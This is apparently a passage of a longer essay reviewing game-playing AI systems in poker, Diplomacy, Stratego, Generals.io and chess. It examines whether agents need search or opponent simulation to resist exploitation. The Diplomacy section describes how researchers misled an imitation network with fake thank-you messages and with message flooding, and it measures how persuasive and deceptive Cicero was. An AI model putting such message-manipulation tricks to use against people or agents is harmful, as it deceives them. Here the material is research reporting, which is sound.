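In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em over 20 days against four professionals who specialized in the game. The professionals shared a $200,000 prize pool, with larger shares for those who did better. Libratus won by an average of $14.70 a hand, or 147 thousandths of the big blind, a compulsory bet of $100. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* gives the final lead as $1,766,250 in chips. A player who folded every hand at once would lose $75 a hand. Libratus beat each of the four professionals individually, and the chance of such a result by luck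 was about 0.0002 if the hands were independent.

In the first two betting rounds, Libratus normally followed its blueprint. From the third round on, or earlier if little of the hand remained, it searched for a new plan. The search ran to the end of the hand, so it needed no continuation strategies, but it still had to allow for an opponent who might not follow the blueprint. For each hand the opponent could hold, the simulated opponent chose between entering the part of the game that Libratus was re-planning and taking the payoff expected under the blueprint. The simulated opponent would enter if the new plan had a weakness to exploit, so the search looked for a plan that gave the opponent no reason to enter. Brown and Sandholm call this "safe" search.

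An "unsafe" search assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. Brown and Sandholm compared safe and unsafe search in three smaller poker games where they could calculate exploitability exactly. Safe search reduced exploitability by more than a factor of four in all three games. Unsafe search did even better in one game, but in another it raised exploitability from 41 to 397 thousandths of a big blind per hand. A program that relies on a wrong assumption about its opponent can therefore be far more exploitable than one that doesn't search.

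They also tested bets that the program hadn't prepared for. When the program treated such a bet as the nearest familiar size, its exploitability was 1,465 thousandths of a big blind per hand. When it computed a new response with safe search, this fell to 119. That is good evidence for a narrow version of premise 3, since a policy that treats unfamiliar moves as familiar ones can lose heavily to an opponent who knows how it classifies them. These are worst-case figures, though, and an ordinary opponent would gain less.

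Matches against Baby Tartanian8, the leading poker program of 2016, give some idea of how much search helped Libratus in normal play. Using only its blueprint, the strategy it had computed in advance, Libratus lost by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a margin of error of 15, so the two programs were about equal. With full search, Libratus won by 63 thousandths, with a margin of error of 28.

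According to Communications of the ACM, the professionals' basic strategy was to hunt for weaknesses throughout the match, and Libratus foiled it by making repairs in the background. In the first betting round, Libratus usually rounded unfamiliar bets to familiar sizes, so the professionals could look for sizes that it rounded badly. Each evening the program picked out bet sizes that they had used often and that were far from any in its blueprint. It computed responses overnight and added the finished ones by morning. In the later betting rounds, it could also change its own bet sizes between hands, which forced the professionals to keep adapting to new situations too.

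Libratus learned very little about the professionals themselves. It used their bets to decide which gaps to fill, then filled them with equilibrium calculations that would work against anyone. The program made these repairs after the professionals had used the bets for a day, so it was not anticipating countermoves. The repairs still worked because a single hand has little effect on the result of a 120,000-hand match. Brown and Sandholm report no match against professionals with the repairs switched off, so it's unclear how much the repairs contributed to the winning margin.

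### Pluribus

With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees safety. Brown and Sandholm (2019) explain this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player works out a different equilibrium and takes their place in it, the players may end up bunched together. Counterfactual regret minimisation is also not certain to find an equilibrium with six players. Pluribus therefore had no such guarantee in six-player no-limit hold'em, and the case for it rests on its results.

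Pluribus's blueprint took eight days to compute on one 64-core server, at an estimated cost of $144 in rented computing. The program relied on the blueprint mainly in the first betting round and searched in the later ones. Early in a hand, the search stopped before the end of the hand and let each remaining player choose among four continuation strategies. One was the blueprint itself. Each of the other three multiplied the blueprint's probability of folding, calling or raising by five, then rescaled all the probabilities to add up to 1. For example, if the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 50% and raises 30%, the version biased towards folding has weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3, so it folds about 56% of the time.

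Pluribus also planned for hands it didn't hold. If it bet only with excellent cards, opponents would learn to fold whenever it bet. So it first worked out how it would act with every possible hand, balanced those actions across all the hands to stay unpredictable, and then looked up the action for its actual cards. A search took between 1 and 33 seconds.

The program met professionals in two formats:

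| Match | Hands | Average win per hand (thousandths of a big blind) | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One copy of Pluribus against five professionals | 10,000 | 48 | 25 |
| Five copies of Pluribus against one professional | 10,000 | 32 | 15 |

In the first match, five players at a time came from a pool of thirteen who had each won at least $1 million at poker. In the second, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands. These wins are less certain than Libratus's. Brown and Sandholm used a statistical method that removes much of the luck, and still estimated a 2.8% chance that the program would do so well in the first match without a real advantage. Ferguson's individual losses were too small to rule out bad luck.

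The professionals could adapt to their opponents' play. They kept the same aliases throughout the first match so that everyone could track each other's tendencies, and the organisers did not try to disguise Pluribus. But Pluribus played a fixed strategy that did not respond to its opponents' tendencies, so it would not have adjusted if Elias had started to bluff twice as often.

Pluribus still had to estimate which cards its opponents might hold, so it assumed that they had bet as it would have in their place. This is a sort of opponent model, the same for every player. To reduce the risk of relying on it, Pluribus started each search at the beginning of the current betting round and allowed for the other players having acted differently since then.

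### Simulation without a forecast of anyone

The poker results count against premise 4 if "simulating what people would do" means forecasting particular people. Libratus and Pluribus beat some of the world's best players with almost no information about them as individuals. They prepared for what an opponent *could* do, using strategies that made most of those moves unprofitable.

But both programs used simulation. Pluribus spent 12,400 processor-hours simulating hands before it played a human, and then simulated more during play. If premise 4 means only that a system must work out at some stage how its opponents might respond to different actions, poker supports it. To defend their argument about language models, the sceptics would then need evidence that the models do this neither in training nor when they act. Poker is also unusually easy to simulate. Its rules specify every legal move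 and payoff, so a program can generate as much accurate practice as its computing budget allows.

Unlike the die-roller in rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium player in hold'em wins money from bad players, because they can make many mistakes that lose money even if the equilibrium player doesn't adapt to them. But a player who studied their bad habits could win much more.

### Exploiting weak players safely

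In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, scissors gains an average of 0.35 points a round against the opponent who favours paper, and paper gains 0.10. But a player who always chooses scissors can lose a full point a round once the opponent notices and switches to rock. A *restricted response* is a compromise in which the player acts as though the opponent will follow the observed pattern with probability *p* and otherwise choose the most damaging reply.

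For *p* = 0.7, the best restricted response is to play paper a third of the time, scissors two thirds and rock never. It gains

⅓(0.10) + ⅔(0.35) ≈ 0.27

a round, about three quarters of the maximum, and can lose at most a third of a point a round on average. A cruder compromise would be to play always-scissors a third of the time and choose at random otherwise. It has the same worst case but gains only 0.12. So the player does much better by working out how the opponent could strike back than by diluting a risky strategy with a safe one.

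*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes a program that exploits an opponent's habits while limiting its own expected loss. The program counts how often the opponent takes each kind of action, and treats a habit as real only when the evidence clearly separates it from equilibrium play. It builds a cautious model from the confirmed habits and computes restricted responses to it. Before using a response, it calculates how much the worst possible opponent could win against the complete strategy, and rejects the strategy if that amount exceeds a set limit. A mistake in the opponent model can reduce the program's winnings but can't push its expected loss over the limit, because the worst-case calculation doesn't use the model.

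They tested the new program against 24 scripted opponents in Leduc hold'em, a game with six cards and two betting rounds. It gained 6.2 times as much as a program that waited for firm proof of profit before exploiting an opponent. A program that used the same estimates but mixed a full best reply with safe play, like the crude compromise above, exceeded the budget 13.6 times over. In audits of 36,000 hands across three small games, the new program stayed within its limits every time. The games have to be small because the check examines every possible reply. In the largest one, the program often could not confirm any of its opponent's habits in a short match, so it played safely but gained little.

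In larger games, the program has to exploit the opponent's weaknesses while searching only part of the way ahead. Earlier methods assumed that the opponent would play perfectly beyond the search limit, so they missed later mistakes. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) addresses this by extending continuation strategies. Beyond the limit, the program considers one case in which the opponent plays as a supplied model predicts and another in which the opponent chooses freely from a list of strategies.

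The clearest example is a tiny game of Battleships with four squares and one ship, against an opponent who always shoots at the top-left corner last, so the winning plan is to put the ship there. A leading earlier method won 25% of the time when it looked one or two of the opponent's moves ahead, and found the plan only when it looked three ahead. The new method won every game, even when it looked only one move ahead. Against opponents who made late mistakes, it could more than double the gain. But someone has to provide the opponent model. In Leduc hold'em, a list of only two continuation strategies also left the program somewhat exploitable, even at its most cautious setting.

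AlphaExploitem, a poker program by Murgoci and colleagues, adapts to opponents without any search during play. Its neural network takes in a record of earlier hands against the same opponent before choosing each action. It trained against past versions of itself and a set of deliberately bad players, such as one who raises almost every time and one who nearly always folds. In Leduc hold'em, it won 1.10 big blinds per hand against the bad players from its training and 1.16 against bad players it had not trained against. When the researchers hid the earlier hands from the network, its winnings fell by about half. AlphaExploitem came close to breaking even against an equilibrium player.

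These results are a problem for a strict reading of premises 3 and 4, since a policy that does not compute possible futures when it acts still adjusted to unfamiliar opponents. The Leduc tests did not measure how far it could adjust to a countermove, because the bad players never changed strategy, so none of them noticed that AlphaExploitem was exploiting them and set a trap.

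## How much did looking ahead add against human Diplomacy players?

Researchers have tested programs for the board game Diplomacy against people who change their strategy. They had one trained policy play with and without search, and invited expert players to look for its weaknesses.

In Diplomacy, as in six-player poker, an equilibrium strategy does not guarantee safety. Diplomacy's seven players also need each other's help, and no strategy is safe if the other six unite against the player using it. So a program has to consider both what people could do and what they will probably do.

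### The game

Each player controls one European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, and 34 of them contain supply centres, which determine how many armies and fleets a player can keep. Anyone who controls 18 centres wins. On each turn, the players secretly write an order for each of their units, then reveal their orders together. A unit can stay put, move to a neighbouring province, support another unit or carry an army across water. When two equally supported units try to enter the same province, neither gets in. Players therefore rarely make progress without support from a neighbour, who may promise it and then attack.

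If nobody wins outright, a common scoring system squares each player's number of centres and divides by the total of the squares. Suppose that four players survive with 10, 8, 8 and 8 centres. The leader scores

10² / (10² + 8² + 8² + 8²) = 100/292 ≈ 34%.

The seven players' scores add up to 100%, so the average is 1/7, or 14.3%. Researchers often test a program by playing one copy of it against six copies of another. If the single copy scores more than 14.3%, it is doing better than its opponents.

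### Adding one turn of search

In the "no-press" version of the game, players cannot talk and have to read each other's intentions from the moves. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, built a program called SearchBot for this version. Its blueprint is a neural network that learned to imitate people from 46,148 online games. The blueprint can play by itself, and it then acts purely from learned habit. SearchBot uses the same blueprint but adds a search on every turn:

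1. The blueprint lists the most likely sets of orders for each of the seven players, usually five sets per unit.
2. The program tries out combinations of these orders. It plays each one forward for two or three rounds of movement, with everyone following the blueprint, and then estimates the players' final scores.
3. Regret matching, the method from poker, adjusts all seven players' choices to one another over hundreds or thousands of repetitions.
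4. SearchBot plays its own part of the result.

In one example from the opening turn, the blueprint moved Turkey's army in Smyrna to Constantinople 62% of the time and to Armenia, on the Russian border, 25% of the time. The search estimated that Turkey's final score would be 12.8% after moving to Constantinople and 13.8% after moving to Armenia. It changed the probabilities to 3% for Constantinople and 83% for Armenia.

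The simulated opponents can change their orders for the current turn in response to what SearchBot might do. If Turkey always attacked, the simulated Russia would learn to defend. But their reactions on later turns come only from the learned blueprint, so SearchBot searches only the current turn.

Looking ahead one turn made a large difference against other programs. DipNet, an earlier network that also imitates people, was the usual benchmark. Against six copies of DipNet, the blueprint scored 20.2% and SearchBot scored 51.1%. A version of SearchBot that considered only two sets of orders per player still did far better than the blueprint.

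SearchBot also did well against people. It played 116 anonymous games on a popular Diplomacy website, scoring 26.6% (with a standard error of 3.2 points) and ranking 17th of 901 players. However, Gray and colleagues did not enter the blueprint in these games, so we can't tell from the result how much of SearchBot's success came from search. They also fixed bugs and updated the program during the three months of play.

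### Two champions look for weaknesses

The exploitation test compares the two programs. Gray and colleagues invited Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who had finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, to play repeatedly against six copies of the same program. The humans played 35 games against each program, five as each European power.

| Six copies of | Average human score |
|---|---:|
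| DipNet | 39.1% |
| The blueprint | 22.5% |
| SearchBot | 5.7% |

The humans could exploit both networks that played from habit, but they did much worse than average against the same blueprint with one turn of search added. This is the most direct evidence in Diplomacy for the weaker version of premise 3, that playing from habit usually does worse against people who adapt.

But improving the imitator helped about as much as adding search. Replacing DipNet with the blueprint, an improved imitator, reduced the humans' score by 16.6 percentage points, and adding search reduced it by another 16.8. The second reduction is proportionally larger and took the humans from above average to below, but the first shows that better training can make a policy much harder to exploit even without search.

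The test was also small, with only 35 games against SearchBot. The humans' entire 5.7% came from the five games they played as France, in which they averaged 40%. They scored nothing in the other 30 games, whereas they scored something with every power against the blueprint, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The French result could be luck, or the experts may have found a weakness that five games are too few to confirm. They had scored only 4.3% as France against the blueprint.

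Other features of the test could have affected the result in either direction. For each power, the humans played DipNet first, then the blueprint and finally SearchBot, so they had the most practice when they played SearchBot but may also have been tired. SearchBot used fast settings that took about two minutes a turn, and a slower search might have been stronger. Moore and Fried had earned their titles in the version of the game with talking, so specialists in the silent version might have done better. Finally, a table with six identical programs is unusual. SearchBot assumes that the other players choose their orders much as it does, which was true of five of its six opponents in these games.

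SearchBot was weak at countering a player who was about to win. Late in a game, the other players need to stop fighting each other and combine against the leader, but SearchBot sometimes kept attacking the players it needed as allies. Gray and colleagues confirmed that, in some of these positions, none of the orders it considered could have prevented the loss. With about 26 possible orders per unit, a player with ten units has roughly 26¹⁰, or 141 trillion, combinations to choose from, and SearchBot would normally examine 50. The search could also fail because of the blueprint policy underneath it, which takes only the board and the most recent moves as input. That may not be enough to predict how a player will behave after SearchBot has attacked them.

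### A best reply to the wrong forecast

Search can treat the opponents' behaviour as fixed, or it can let them adjust. Gray and colleagues compared these approaches by building BRBot, which uses the same blueprint as SearchBot and the same kind of list of possible orders. BRBot assumes that the other six players will follow the blueprint and picks the orders that do best against it.

| One copy of | Against six blueprints | Against six SearchBots | Against six BRBots |
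|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The blueprint | – | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| BRBot | 69.3% | 11.1% | – |
| SearchBot | 52.7% | – | 17.2% |

Against six blueprints, BRBot's forecast of its opponents is exactly right, and it scores even more than SearchBot. Against six SearchBots, the forecast is wrong and BRBot scores below average, while one SearchBot against six BRBots scores slightly above average. Always playing scissors involves the same trade-off, since it does well against an opponent who favours paper but loses to one who plays rock.

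Most of the improvement over the blueprint came from comparing possible futures, even with a fixed model of the opponents. Allowing for opponents who also optimise added a smaller advantage, and only against opponents who did optimise. Moore and Fried did not play against BRBot, so we don't know whether they would have learned to exploit its assumptions.

### Copying SearchBot without the search

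If search finds good moves, a network might learn to play those moves directly. Gray and colleagues trained such a network, SearchBot-clone, on games that SearchBot had played against itself. They did this because they wanted to train another program to exploit SearchBot. That training requires a huge number of games, and SearchBot takes at least a minute per turn, while SearchBot-clone needs just one pass through a neural network.

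The researchers then trained one exploiter against the clone and another against the blueprint. Each played against six copies of its target, which did not change, and improved by trial and error. The one trained against the blueprint scored at least 54%, and the one trained against the clone scored at least 42%. These are lower limits on what an opponent could achieve, since a better exploiter might score more.

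SearchBot's clone kept some of the protection that search had provided, but an opponent with enough practice could still score nearly three times the average against it. Gray and colleagues believe that SearchBot itself is almost certainly much less exploitable. This is plausible because SearchBot can recalculate in positions where the clone only repeats what it has learned, but they did not test it by training an exploiter against SearchBot.

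### Talking an imitator into a blunder

In the full game, players negotiate in private before each turn, so an opponent can exploit a program's habits through messages as well as moves. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes a network trained on human games to predict players' orders from the board and the conversation. In one position, the network gave England a 94% chance of sending an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium instead. England had not agreed to this, but the network's estimate for a move to Belgium was now 85%.

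People usually send such thanks after a real agreement, so the network probably learned to associate thanks with the agreed move and became more likely to make that move after receiving the message. Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022) describes a similar trick, in which a player says they are glad the program agreed to move its unit out of Paris. The program might then leave Paris undefended.

An opponent who knows the pattern can fake the signal, as with Clausewitz's rule about exposed troops. The program needs some way to detect that the move is bad for it, which more records of honest thanks would not provide.

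### Predictions that balance habit and self-interest

Cicero, Meta's program for the full game, handles this problem with a planning method called *piKL*. The method starts from a network's prediction of what a person would do, called the *anchor policy*, and adjusts it to account for the player's self-interest. Meta's researchers started from human play because programs that learned Diplomacy only through self-play had played badly with people.

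Let τ be the anchor policy for a player and π the corrected prediction. piKL assumes that the player wants to maximise

expected score of π − λ × D(π, τ).

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The number λ determines how strongly the anchor holds. For a given estimate *Q*(*a*) of the score that action *a* would bring, the solution is

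π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ),

where ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. An action becomes more likely if people usually take it in such situations, and also if it would benefit the player.

Suppose that England has promised to leave a French port alone. From the conversation, the anchor policy gives a 90% chance that England keeps the promise and a 10% chance that it attacks. The estimated final scores for England are 0.14 if it keeps the promise and 0.20 if it attacks. With these invented numbers, piKL predicts the following:

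| λ | Predicted chance of an attack |
|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 12% |
| 0.03 | 45% |
| 0.01 | 98% |

A large λ keeps the prediction close to what people usually do after such a promise, while a small λ moves it toward what a purely self-interested player would do. Because the other player's type is unknown, Cicero uses six values of λ between 0.001 and 0.3 and treats them as equally likely. In this example, the average prediction is a 62% chance of an attack, ignoring a further adjustment that Cicero makes for uncertain positions. Cicero rates a promise as less likely to be kept when the player who made it would gain by breaking it. It has no separate lie detector for incoming messages.

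The scores *Q* also depend on what everyone else does, so piKL repeats the calculation many times, updating each player's predicted policy in response to the others.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) combined a version of this approach with self-play to train Diplodocus, an agent for the silent game. Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, in which each game had one program and six people. The two versions had the highest average scores of all 48 participants who played more than two games. The tournament tested training and search together, so unlike the exploitation test, it can't separate their effects.

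### How Cicero chose its moves and messages

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* how Cicero combined this planning with a language model. Cicero followed these steps during a turn, and revised its plan whenever it sent or received a message.

A network trained on human games predicted each player's orders from the board, recent moves and Cicero's own conversations. Cicero then narrowed the possibilities to 35 sets of orders per player, some from this network and others from a policy that had improved through self-play while staying close to human play.

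Cicero corrected its predictions by running piKL separately on six pairs, each made up of itself and one other player. It used pairs because conversations were private. For example, if Cicero and Austria secretly plan an attack on France, the prediction for France must not assume that France knows. For each pair, Cicero simulated the coming turn 256 times. It took the other five players' moves from the self-play policy and used another network to estimate how good the resulting position was for each player.

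**Choose an action.** Cicero merged these predictions, allowing for the possibility that other players had made secret agreements with each other. It then picked the action *a* with the highest value of

expected score of *a* + 0.003 × ln τ(*a*).

The second term raises the score of actions that fit what Cicero has said. If one action is ten times as likely as another given the conversation, it gets a bonus of 0.003 × ln 10 ≈ 0.007, or about 0.7 percentage points of the final score. Cicero would therefore do what it had said when the options were nearly equal, but drop a plan if another option was clearly better.

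To write a message, Cicero gave its language model a pair of planned actions, one for itself and one for the recipient. Its own action was the one it currently intended to play. For the recipient, it chose the action that would help Cicero most among those the recipient might plausibly accept. The language model then turned the plan into an ordinary message, such as a request for support.

Cicero filtered its messages in three ways. Sixteen classifiers screened for nonsense and together rejected 53% of the messages in its tournament games. Another filter removed messages that made Cicero's planned action seem less likely. The third was used when the choice of message seemed to matter. Cicero took eight possible messages, predicted how the recipient would act after reading each one, estimated its own resulting score, and threw out the worst three. Diplomacy experts compared pairs of accepted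 and rejected messages, and when they had a preference, they chose the accepted one 62% of the time.

Cicero includes a language model, but it made its decisions by explicitly searching over how people would respond to different actions, and sometimes to different words. It is therefore not an example of anticipation without simulation, and sceptics can accept everything it achieved and still say that a language model alone could not have done it.

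In one test position, planning helped Cicero predict England's moves from its messages without being talked into a bad deal. Cicero, playing France, had offered to end a fight with England. When England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that the English fleet would withdraw, and moved its own forces away. When England sent a hostile reply, Cicero predicted an attack with about 90% probability and stayed to defend. In a third version, England agreed but also asked Cicero to abandon two valuable provinces. Cicero withdrew its fleet but kept its armies in place, because withdrawing them would have made it too vulnerable.

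### Cicero's results, and what produced them

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. It scored 25.8% on average, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and finished in the top 10% of players who took part in more than one game. The opponents did not know that one of the players was a program, and none said during a game that they suspected it.

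Cicero used planning in all its league games, so the evidence on what planning added comes from games between programs. In Brown and colleagues' simulations, one Cicero scored 32.0% against six agents that imitated human moves and messages, while one imitation agent scored 4.5% against six Ciceros. The gap reflects Cicero's better estimates of positions as well as its search. When the researchers replaced those estimates with ones learned only from human games, Cicero's score against the imitation agents fell to 25.8%.

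The imitation agents were also easy to manipulate. A version of Cicero that sent about four times as many messages scored 50.4% against them, and the content of the messages seemed to matter little. In human games, players who exchange many friendly messages tend to be allies, so the imitation agents responded to the extra messages as if they were already allied with the sender. Against six ordinary Ciceros, this version scored 15.7%, close to average.

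Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero considered only how its messages would affect the current turn's actions, and did not model their effect on its relationships over the rest of the game. Its messages could mention later moves, but a network that imitated people supplied those moves without any planning. If a misleading message would win a province now but lose Cicero an ally for the next three years of the game, Cicero's planning could account for the province but had no direct way to account for the lost trust.

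Later tests suggest that Cicero won mainly through its moves. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, including top players. Cicero won nearly all of them. But players who were asked to guess which opponents were programs could reliably identify Cicero, and it was less persuasive and less deceptive than the human players. The researchers measured persuasion by checking whether a player who had planned one move switched to another after someone suggested it.

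In 180 further games, all seven players were copies of Cicero, but only three could send messages. Depending on the game, those three could use full language, discuss only game actions, or send random messages from old games. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres. The best form of communication added 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9, so it may have been no better than random messages.

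But copies of Cicero may be unusually hard to influence with words. Against the gullible imitation agents, Cicero's score fell from 32.0% to 13.7% when it couldn't send messages. Human players are probably somewhere between the two. The tests still give little reason to credit Cicero's victories to skill at manipulating people, even though it was simulating their responses.

### Putting the results of search into a language model

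In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) apply the idea behind SearchBot's clone to a general language model. They had DipNet play silent games and used piKL to estimate how good different orders were. Then they trained Llama 3 8B, a fairly small language model from Meta, to favour the orders that the search rated highly. The resulting program, DipLLM, writes orders one unit at a time, taking the earlier orders into account, and does no search during play.

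Against six DipNets, the language model scored 9.9% when it wrote orders one unit at a time without this training, and 29.4% with it. The higher score beats the 20.2% SearchBot's blueprint scored against DipNet but is well below SearchBot's 51.1%, although the test conditions may have differed.

In a mixed group of programs that all played without search, DipLLM scored 23.0% and Cicero 20.8%. DipLLM also won more than a seventh of its games against six Ciceros that did use search, and it needed 10–20% of Cicero's time per turn. A policy without search can therefore match opponents that search, at least when its training included the results of earlier searches.

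Search still improved DipLLM, so training had not given it everything that search could provide. In a small test, its score rose from 16.7% without search to 18.1% with five simulations per decision and 20.2% with ten. The paper names the opponent in this test as Cicero in one place and DipNet in another.

DipLLM weakens the claim that an agent must simulate its opponents when it acts. But it learned from data that search produced, so it doesn't show that an agent can do without simulation altogether. It also played only against programs, and none of them was trained to exploit it. An exploiter trained against SearchBot's clone, which had also learned from search, scored at least 42%.

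## Can a trained network anticipate countermoves without searching?

SearchBot's clone, which plays Diplomacy without search, did badly against an opponent trained to exploit it. But other networks that never search have beaten some of the best human players. These networks are the hardest test of premise 3, because they rely on learned habits in games where nearly every position is new.

### DeepNash

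In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and then moves them one at a time. When one piece attacks another, both players see what they are, and the lower-ranked one usually leaves the board. The first player to capture the other side's Flag wins. A player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways, whereas Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible hands. With so much hidden information, the search methods that worked for poker require too much computation.

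*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a neural network that plays Stratego without search. DeepNash learned from about 5.5 billion games against itself. Its inputs are its own pieces, the last 40 moves and what the rules reveal about each enemy piece, and it outputs probabilities for its next move. It has no separate model of the opponent.

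Simple self-play can go round in circles, as the two copies did in rock-paper-scissors. Regret matching gets past this by averaging over all the rounds, but such an average is hard to compute for a large neural network. DeepNash's training changes the payoffs instead:

adjusted payoff = payoff − η ln(π(*a*)/ρ(*a*)) + η ln(π′(*b*)/ρ′(*b*)).

Here π(*a*) is the probability with which the player chooses action *a*, and ρ(*a*) is its probability under a fixed reference policy. The last term makes the same comparison for the opponent's action *b*, and η sets the strength of the adjustment. Players lose points for favouring an action more than the reference does, which damps the circling until both players' policies settle. The program then makes the settled policy its new reference and repeats the process.

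In matching pennies, a simple example, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, both show heads half the time. With η = 0.2 and a reference that shows heads 99.9% of the time, the player who wants a match settles at 90% heads and the other player at 26%. Further repetitions bring both towards 50%. In small games this process provably approaches an equilibrium. Stratego is too large for anyone to calculate how exploitable DeepNash is, so the evidence for DeepNash's strength is its match record.

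DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website in April 2022, which put it third in the site's rankings. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight other programs, none of which it had played in training. In one game against a person, it chased a strong piece with a low-ranked Scout, as though the Scout were the Marshal, its top-ranked piece. The opponent sent a Spy, which can capture a Marshal, and lost it to the Scout.

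However, an early version gave every legal move some small probability, so an opponent could shuffle pieces back and forth until it blundered. Perolat and colleagues fixed this by training the network to drop very unlikely moves and by filtering out some remaining mistakes during play.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to discount the Gravon result. Most strong players had left the site by the time DeepNash played there. Its opponents also didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who tried it beat it.

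### Stratego with and without search

Sokota and colleagues built a stronger program, Ataraxos, which can play with or without search. Its network learned from 163 million games against itself. When it searches, it chooses a move as follows:

1. A second network guesses what the opponent's hidden pieces might be, and produces many possible versions of the board.
2. For each move it is considering, Ataraxos plays up to 40 moves ahead on these boards, with its own network playing both sides.
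3. The network estimates who is winning in the positions it reaches.
4. Ataraxos raises the probability of moves that turned out well, but stays close to what its network would have done without search.

Ataraxos, using search, played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned extra money for each win.

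The program played games without search because the network that guesses hidden pieces was still in training when another match began. The match was in Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, against three of the four top-ranked players. Each series lasted 50 games, and the players again knew that the program would not adapt.

| Opponent | Search | Won | Lost | Drawn |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
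| Axel Hangg (ranked 4th) | No | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Sébastien Crot (ranked 3rd) | No | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Pim Niemeijer (ranked 1st) | No | 26 | 21 | 3 |
| Pim Niemeijer (ranked 1st) | Yes | 31 | 14 | 5 |

These results are hard to reconcile with a strict reading of premise 3. Three experts each had 50 games to study a policy that only repeated what it had learned, and none outscored it. The program's narrow win over Niemeijer could be luck, but its wins over the other two were clearer. Adding search then raised its score against Niemeijer from 55% to 67%, counting draws as half, even though he already had 50 games of practice against much the same style of play.

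In full Stratego, search raised the program's Elo rating from 2095 to 2218. Under the usual formula, a player with a lead of *d* points should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

which is 67% for a lead of 123. Sokota and colleagues warn that Elo ratings fit Stratego imperfectly. The search took about 1.26 seconds a move, roughly 300 times as long as the network alone.

Search could also weaken play. When the researchers removed the rule that keeps the search close to the network's own choices, the rating fell to 1733, far below the rating without search. The search always simulates the opponent as a copy of Ataraxos, so without that rule it finds moves that exploit the copy's quirks and fail against anyone else. BRBot had the same problem in Diplomacy when it mispredicted its opponents.

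### A faster war game

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) tested a network without search over a longer period. In Generals.io, two players spread armies across a grid and try to capture each other's base, called the general. They see only the cells next to their own territory, and a new turn begins every half second. The network trained for seven days on four graphics processors, playing only against its current self and learning only from wins and losses.

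One fixed version of the network then played 1,147 rated games over two months. It won 82.5% of them and came first in all ten weekly rankings. It beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, by 189 games to 67. Mithraaaa had plenty of opportunity to adapt over so many games, but the total doesn't show whether Mithraaaa did better towards the end. The network also won all 13 rated games against Human.exe, a program that works out routes and interceptions every turn. A network that doesn't search can therefore beat a program that plans poorly. Straka and colleagues did not add search to their network, so their results don't show how much search would have helped.

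### Chess from memory of someone else's search

Chess has no hidden information, and its best programs search heavily. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of that search a network could replace. They took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess program at the time, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, spending 50 milliseconds on each. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken one processor about 24 years. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, the network scores every legal move and picks the one with the highest score.

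The network reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, though only 1.3% of their starting positions were in its training data. What it learned in training therefore usually worked in new positions too.

The network's rating against other programs was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do, and that people resign lost positions while programs play on. Playing on helps the network's opponents because the network can't tell a quick win from a slow one and sometimes switches between them. To prevent this, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the network's top moves when all of them were winning, so search gave the network a little help. The ratings of the two groups may also not be comparable. The researchers acknowledge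 that opponents who play the network repeatedly might find weaknesses.

They ran a tournament that included two other programs, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, with and without search:

| Program | Network picks a move directly | Network scores positions | With search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

The new network's tournament rating was 2299, while Stockfish reached 2711 with the settings that had produced the training data. Search raised Leela's rating 440 points above that of the better network alone. The Elo formula implies that this network would score only about 7% against the version that searches. Search added much more in chess than in Stratego. One reason may be that good Stratego players act partly at random, which narrows the gap between strong and weak players.

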